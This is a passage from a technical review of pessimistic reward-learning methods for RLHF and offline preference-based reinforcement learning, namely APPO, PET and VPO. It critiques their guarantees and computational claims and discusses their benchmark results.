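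A more obvious penalty would be the increase in average log-loss relative to $\hat r$. According to Kang and Oh, this doesn't guarantee statistical efficiency because the game has no multiplier for the likelihood constraint. As a rough calculation, suppose a reward that is wrong by $e$ on typical recorded pairs can underrate the comparator by $Ce$. Under APPO's penalty, this error lowers the objective by at most $Ce$ and raises it by $\lambda e$, so it can't lower the objective overall if $\lambda>C$. But the log-loss is flat near its minimum, so for nearly even choices the error raises it by only about $e^2/8$. With a weight of one on the log-loss, the minimization settles at $e=4C$ and underrates the comparator by $4C^2$, however many comparisons there are. A weight that grows with the data would remove this problem.

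APPO's theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed $C_{\rm TR}$, the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and under $\mu$. Nobody knows this number in advance. If the best policy always gives a response that $\mu$ gives once in a million times, it is a million. The number of labelled comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{C_{\rm TR}^2\,\kappa^2H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

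where $H$ is the number of steps and $|\mathcal R|$ is the size of the class of per-step rewards. Kang and Oh say this matches FREEHAND. But halving the error can take 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories, compared with 4 times for FREEHAND, which they present as the price of a method people can run.

The APPO paper calls its method computationally efficient. The search for $f$ has no closed form, and the paper acknowledges that it is generally nonconvex. APPO is oracle-efficient, since the number of rounds grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the oracle must minimize over a whole function class in each round. APPO removes the explicit confidence set but not the NP-hardness. In the 3-SAT class, K and L have fixed rewards, so $\mathcal D$ is zero for every member. Because APPO starts from the uniform policy, its first minimization would already solve MAX-3-SAT.

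The practical version repeatedly takes one gradient step on the value networks and then one on the policy, without completing any of these minimizations. It also uses a tuned $\lambda$ and replaces the environment model with the recorded next state.

Kang and Oh tested this version on eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with preference labels computed from the true rewards. The strongest baseline, MR, uses the same kind of reward model but keeps it fixed while a standard offline algorithm trains the policy. The table gives success rates in percent after training on 1,000 comparisons, averaged over five random seeds. The last column shows the results of training the baseline's algorithm on the true rewards.

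| Task | APPO | MR | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.0 | 8.5 | 88.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 63.0 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
| Turn a dial | 81.4 | 69.4 | 75.4 |
| Close a box | 34.2 | 27.0 | 93.4 |
| Open a drawer | 98.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Pull a lever | 77.0 | 89.0 | 98.5 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 18.2 | 26.0 | 78.8 |
| Sweep | 17.4 | 87.5 | 98.3 |

Across these eight tasks and the same eight with 500 comparisons, APPO beat MR in eight of the 16 cases and lost in the other eight. Its mean success rate was 55%, compared with 50% for MR. Its average rank among five methods was 2.1, compared with 2.3 for MR and 3.1 for the next best. APPO is competitive, but the two methods also train their policies differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of the adversarial reward.

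### PET: one pessimistic reward

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order of the game. Their method, PET, first searches for a single pessimistic reward, and any standard algorithm can then optimize a policy against it.

PET represents policies by best-of-$k$ sampling: a base language model writes $k$ responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Let $\pi_r$ be this policy for the reward $r$. PET minimizes

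$$J(\pi_r;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)-\eta\,\ell(r).$$

No separate policy search is needed, because $\pi_r$ already scores highest under $r$ among all best-of-$k$ policies. Each training step samples the responses, picks the one $r$ scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response while still fitting the comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and that PET finds the exact minimizer. With a suitable weight and $n$ comparisons, the loss against any best-of-$k$ policy with coverage coefficient $C$ is then at most

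$$\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\sqrt{6\log(N/\delta)}}{4\sqrt n},$$

where $N$ is the covering number of the class. For $R=1.5$, $C=1$ and a logarithm of only 20, this is about $165/\sqrt n$. It takes some 3,000 comparisons before the bound falls below 3, the largest loss possible.

Another gap in the proof is that it treats the learned reward as the worst one for the final policy, but PET finds the reward whose own best policy scores lowest. In the chatbot example, the plain and joking policies tie under that reward, so a greedy optimizer could return the joking policy, whose worst-case value is 0.48, instead of the mixture with the highest worst-case value. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference, would break such ties by making the best policy unique. Xu and colleagues leave it out because they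 think it causes excessive pessimism.

In their experiments, language models with one billion weights summarized Reddit posts, and a larger model judged the summaries against human ones. With best-of-$k$ sampling, PET raised the win rate by 2.6 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on $k$. They also trained policies with PPO:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty (divergence) | Win rate without it (divergence) |
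|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

PET prevented a collapse without the KL penalty, which is good evidence that it removes errors a policy would otherwise exploit. PET's best result was only slightly better than that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, though its summaries won 57% of direct comparisons. On a second task, writing positive continuations of film reviews, PET scored 98.3 and DPO scored 95.0. A second random seed lowered PET's average to 96.1, with a standard error of 2.2. The conference version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that PET largely removes the reward model's bias towards long responses.

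Xu and colleagues observe that the fine-tuned reward predicts preferences as well as the original does, and infer that it is the most pessimistic reward among those that fit well. But their observation shows only that the reward is in the version space, and other rewards there might score the policy much lower. Fine-tuning starts from the ordinary fit and makes one pass over the data with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$, so it probably explores only nearby rewards.

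### Folding the reward into the policy

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use the KL penalty to eliminate the separate reward model. Their method, VPO, measures a policy by its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The best policy for a given reward then has a closed form,

$$\pi_r(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

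so the policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. VPO sets the overall level by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed *calibration distribution* $\pi_{\rm cal}$.

For offline data, VPO minimizes the negative log-likelihood plus $\alpha$ times the highest regularized value that any policy can achieve under the reward. This is the same trade-off as in PET, apart from the KL term. Substituting the closed form turns it into a loss on the policy alone:

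$$\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm cal}}[\log\pi(y)].$$

The first term is the DPO loss, and the second raises the probability of calibration responses. One ordinary training run replaces the game.

In the earlier example where A beat B in 75 of 100 comparisons, suppose that the reference policy produces A and B equally often, that $\beta=1$, and that the calibration response is always B. The extra term is then $-\alpha\log\pi(B)$, which has the same effect as adding $\alpha$ made-up comparisons that B won. With $\alpha=5$, the estimated gap falls from 1.10 to 0.92.

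The exact minimizer gives zero probability to a response C that appears in neither the comparisons nor the calibration distribution, because the substitution gives every response an independent reward with no lower limit. In theory, VPO therefore avoids the hard search by enlarging the reward class. When a language model represents the policy, however, the rewards depend on shared weights and are no longer independent, and training is nonconvex.

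Cen and colleagues prove their guarantees for rewards that are linear in known features, where the inner minimization is already easy. They report better performance on summarization and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### Guarantees without a worst reward

A KL penalty may even make pessimism unnecessary. Take a single prompt, let rewards lie in an interval of length $B$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the KL-regularized policy for an ordinary fitted reward $\hat r$. Its loss on the regularized objective, compared with the best policy for the true reward $r^\star$, is at most

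$$\frac{e^{B/\beta}}{2\beta}\ \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[\hat r(y)-r^\star(y)\big].$$

This follows because the loss equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from the best policy. That divergence is at most $1/(2\beta^2)$ times the largest variance of the reward error under any policy between the two. Each of these policies assigns each response at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times its reference probability, which bounds the variance.

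If people compare pairs of responses drawn from $\pi_{\rm ref}$, the variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in FREEHAND's bound. The method requires only a policy optimizer and a good fit, which a developer can check on held-out comparisons, and it does not search for a worst reward.

The factor multiplying the variance grows rapidly as $\beta$ shrinks. For $B=3$, it is about 10 when $\beta=1$ and about $5\times10^{13}$ when $\beta=0.1$. But a large $\beta$ restricts which policies the method can match, because the guarantee against a comparator's raw value adds $\beta$ times that comparator's divergence from $\pi_{\rm ref}$. If a policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, its divergence is about 14, which makes the guarantee vacuous at $\beta=1$.

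Published results have similar conditions. Kang and Oh describe DR-PO, a method by Chang and colleagues (2024) that optimizes a policy on the maximum-likelihood reward when the learner can also generate new trajectories. It needs a number of comparisons proportional to $(C_{\rm TR}+C_{\rm SFT})\,\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $C_{\rm SFT}$ is the largest probability ratio to the reference policy among policies close to it in KL divergence. Kang and Oh attribute this extra coefficient to the lack of explicit pessimism.

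Zhan and colleagues also analyse a greedy method for data in which people compare single actions by their long-run value. If the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The data need to cover only the states that the best policy visits, but the comparisons must cover every action in those states. The bound on the loss also grows with the number of actions. For a chatbot that answers one prompt, each possible response is an action, so the comparisons must cover every possible response.

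### How far descent has to go

APPO and PET rely on an oracle to solve the hard minimization. With $k=1$, PET's policy is the base model, so on the 3-SAT class PET's objective is the inner minimization for that model.

But their proofs don't require the exact minimum, only that the learned reward score no higher on the penalized objective than the *true* reward does. If it scores higher by $\varepsilon$, the guarantee loosens by $\varepsilon$ (for APPO, by the average of this excess over the rounds). A search could therefore miss the worst reward by a wide margin and still preserve the guarantee.

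A developer can't check this condition, because the true reward is unknown, and descent may not meet it. In the first two-weight example with $\eta=0.5$, suppose the true weights are $u=v=-1$. Apart from a shared constant, the true reward scores −2, while descent starting from $u=v=1$ finds a reward that scores about 1.9. This loosens the guarantee by about 3.9, almost half the width of the response's possible range of values, −4 to 4. In simulations such as Meta-World, the true reward is available, so researchers could measure the excess by scoring both rewards on the penalized objective after each round.
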